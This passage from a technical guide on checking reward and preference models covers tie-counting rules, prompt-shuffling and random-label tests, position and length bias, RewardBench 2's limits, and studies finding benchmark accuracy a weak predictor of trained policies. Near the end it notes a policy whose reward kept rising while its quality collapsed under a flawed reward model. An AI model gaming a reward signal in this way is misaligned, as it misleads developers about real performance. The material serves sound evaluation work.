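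A constant model gives every answer the same score, so its accuracy depends entirely on how ties are counted. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* counts a pair as correct if the preferred answer is at least as probable as the rejected one. This rule rarely affects results for long answers, whose probabilities are seldom exactly equal, but applied to reward scores it would give a constant model 100%. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) requires a strictly higher score, which would give the same model 0%. Counting a tie as half correct is better because it gives the model 50%, the same as random guessing.

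### Checks that need no retraining

The developer should measure how much scores vary among answers to the same prompt, using a common scale and answers sampled from the policy that the preference model will train. A small spread suggests that training will be slow, but a large spread is only weak evidence that the model is nontrivial, because noise and answer length also spread scores out.

Shuffling the prompts tests whether the scores depend on the prompt. Each pair of answers stays together but gets a prompt from another pair. If accuracy is 64% with the right prompts and 60% with the wrong ones, most of the model's accuracy comes from features of the answers alone. Some of these features may be legitimate, since clear writing is better than muddled writing whatever the prompt. This test therefore can't separate general quality from a shortcut.

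Swapping the two answers tests for position bias in judges that read both at once. A model that scores each answer separately can't have this bias. Evaluators often randomize the order instead, as Ma and colleagues did. This stops the bias from favouring either answer but also hides it, because a judge that always picks the first answer is then right about 50% of the time, the same as one that guesses. Presenting every pair in both orders reveals the difference, though some consistent verdicts may still be wrong.

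Accuracy should also be broken down by annotator group. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 comparisons come from one group and 400 from another, and the model agrees with the first group 80% of the time and the second 30%. Its overall accuracy is 60%, but reversing its predictions would make them more accurate for the second group. If a model fitted to all the comparisons gives every item nearly the same score, fitting a separate model to each group shows whether opposite preferences have cancelled out. Both checks require a record of which group made each comparison.

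A model's accuracy at predicting individual users' preferences should also be compared with that of a model that knows nothing about the user. Ma and colleagues built 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user, in which one answer met that user's recorded criteria and the other deliberately didn't. The best general model picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, without seeing anything about the user. The researchers attribute such results to an overlap between personal criteria and general preferences. The rejected answers also had slightly lower average helpfulness ratings, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 against 4.9 to 5.0, which may have made them easier to identify.

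A model trained with DPO has no separate scores, but ρ can replace the lead in these checks. The developer should also track the preferred answer's own probability, which can fall while the loss improves. Ranking accuracy, which compares the two answers' probabilities directly, is harder to interpret. On one set of human comparisons, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that four preference-tuned models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, though perfect training would typically have reached 93% to 99%. Part of the shortfall came from length, since preferred answers are usually longer and therefore less probable. Dividing the log probabilities by length raised the accuracy to 53% or 54%.

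### Checks that need another fit

Refitting with a weaker penalty shows which scores the penalty determines. In the earlier example of a single win, reducing a ridge penalty from 1 to 0.1 roughly quadruples A's lead over B. If A has won 75 of 100 comparisons, the same change raises its lead only from 1.04 to 1.09. A lead that keeps growing as the penalty weakens reflects the penalty more than the readers' choices. A stable lead can still reflect length, because weakening the penalty doesn't stop the model from using a shortcut that the data support.

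Refitting the model on random labels measures how much it can memorize. The developer replaces each training label with a coin flip, trains the model again and tests it on the real held-out labels. If the refitted model reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the random training labels, a good fit to the real training data is no evidence of learning. The developer can also compare the spread of the two models' scores, because the original model's spread means little if it is no larger than the refitted model's.

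Held-out accuracy, averaged over several sets of random labels, should be close to 50%. If it isn't, the evaluation probably has a fault, such as listing every winner first and breaking ties in favour of the first answer. A model that relies on length passes this check, since random labels are unrelated to length.

### What RewardBench 2 detects

Most developers rely on public benchmarks, which cover only some of these checks. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five areas, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth area, Ties, is the small set described earlier of questions with several equally good answers, and it counts for a sixth of the final score.

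A model that gives every response the same score would stand out on the benchmark. With ties broken at random, it would get about 25% in five areas and zero on Ties, for an average of about 21%. But dividing all of a model's scores by 1,000 wouldn't change its results, because Ties compares score gaps only with each other and the other areas use only the order of the scores. The benchmark therefore can't show whether scores are too close together to train a particular policy. It also can't show whether opposing preferences have cancelled out, because it uses questions with verifiable answers to avoid subjective preferences.

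The benchmark predicts usefulness better for some uses than for others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark scores and their results on these tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern for its own scores on code and mathematics. This is expected because best-of-N sampling and benchmark accuracy both depend only on how a reward model ranks the answers.

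Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard method. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. The policy performed significantly worse when it and the reward model had different starting models, even with some of the reward models with top benchmark scores.

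### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Accuracy was also a weak guide in most later experiments with reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

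The paper explains this by showing that some errors are harmless or even helpful. In the softmax policy described earlier, an answer's parameter grows in proportion to its probability times how far its score is above the average. Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and everything else scores −1. The average is −0.62, so the mediocre answer's parameter grows about 17 times as fast as the best one's, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this, though it is less accurate.

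This suggests a different measure of accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong order as an error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlations were also below 0.4. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts.

Two reward models can have nearly the same accuracy but opposite effects on the policies they are used to train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. When each was used to train a copy of the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

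On one of the benchmarks, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across all the reward models Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated with the policy's performance at 0.22 to 0.38. When a choice counted only if the reasons were also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations come from a handful of models with very similar accuracies, which tends to weaken any correlation with accuracy. Another language model wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

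A benchmark seems to predict training results better when it matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a policy with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%.

Ma and colleagues make a similar claim for personalization, with weaker evidence. Their benchmark's rank correlation with results was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older sets. But they compared only six reward models, so a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They report confidence intervals for each model's accuracy but not for the correlation. They also used the same personal criteria to define the benchmark's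 correct answers and the final grades, which favours their benchmark.

In all three papers, the measure that predicted best was one the researchers had proposed themselves, so independent tests would be valuable. Until those exist, a short training run with the intended policy is better evidence than a benchmark score. People or a judge that played no part in training should grade the policy, because RRM-32B's reward kept rising while the policy trained against it got worse.

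### From sign to remedy

More than one row of this table can apply to the same model:

| Observed sign | Likely cause | Constraint or change that helps |
|---|---|---|
| The graph falls into unlinked groups | Undetermined scores | Comparisons between the groups |
| Leads keep growing as the penalty weakens | A one-sided record | A prior based on typical leads, or soft labels |
| Scores are nearly equal although readers agree | Too heavy a penalty, or a loss that accepts ties | A weaker penalty, or a margin |
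| Pooled scores are flat but each group's own are not | Opposing groups cancel | Separate scores for each group |
| The closure ties options with very different win rates | A cycle in the comparisons | A model that uses win frequencies |
| Training loss is near zero but held-out loss is above 0.693 | Overfitting to single comparisons | Early stopping or data smoothing |
| Every prompt's answers get the same pattern of scores | Reward collapse | Ratings of how much better each winner is |
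| Accuracy is high but the policy's answers score almost alike | Low reward variance | Training on comparisons between the policy's own answers |
| Accuracy disappears on pairs of equal length | A length shortcut | Comparisons in which only length changes |
| Verdicts change when the answers swap places | Position bias | Averaging over both orders |
| DPO loss falls along with the preferred answer's probability | Likelihood displacement | A penalty on that fall, or removing pairs of very similar answers |
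| Scores are equal and the same readers split evenly when asked again | Real indifference | None needed |
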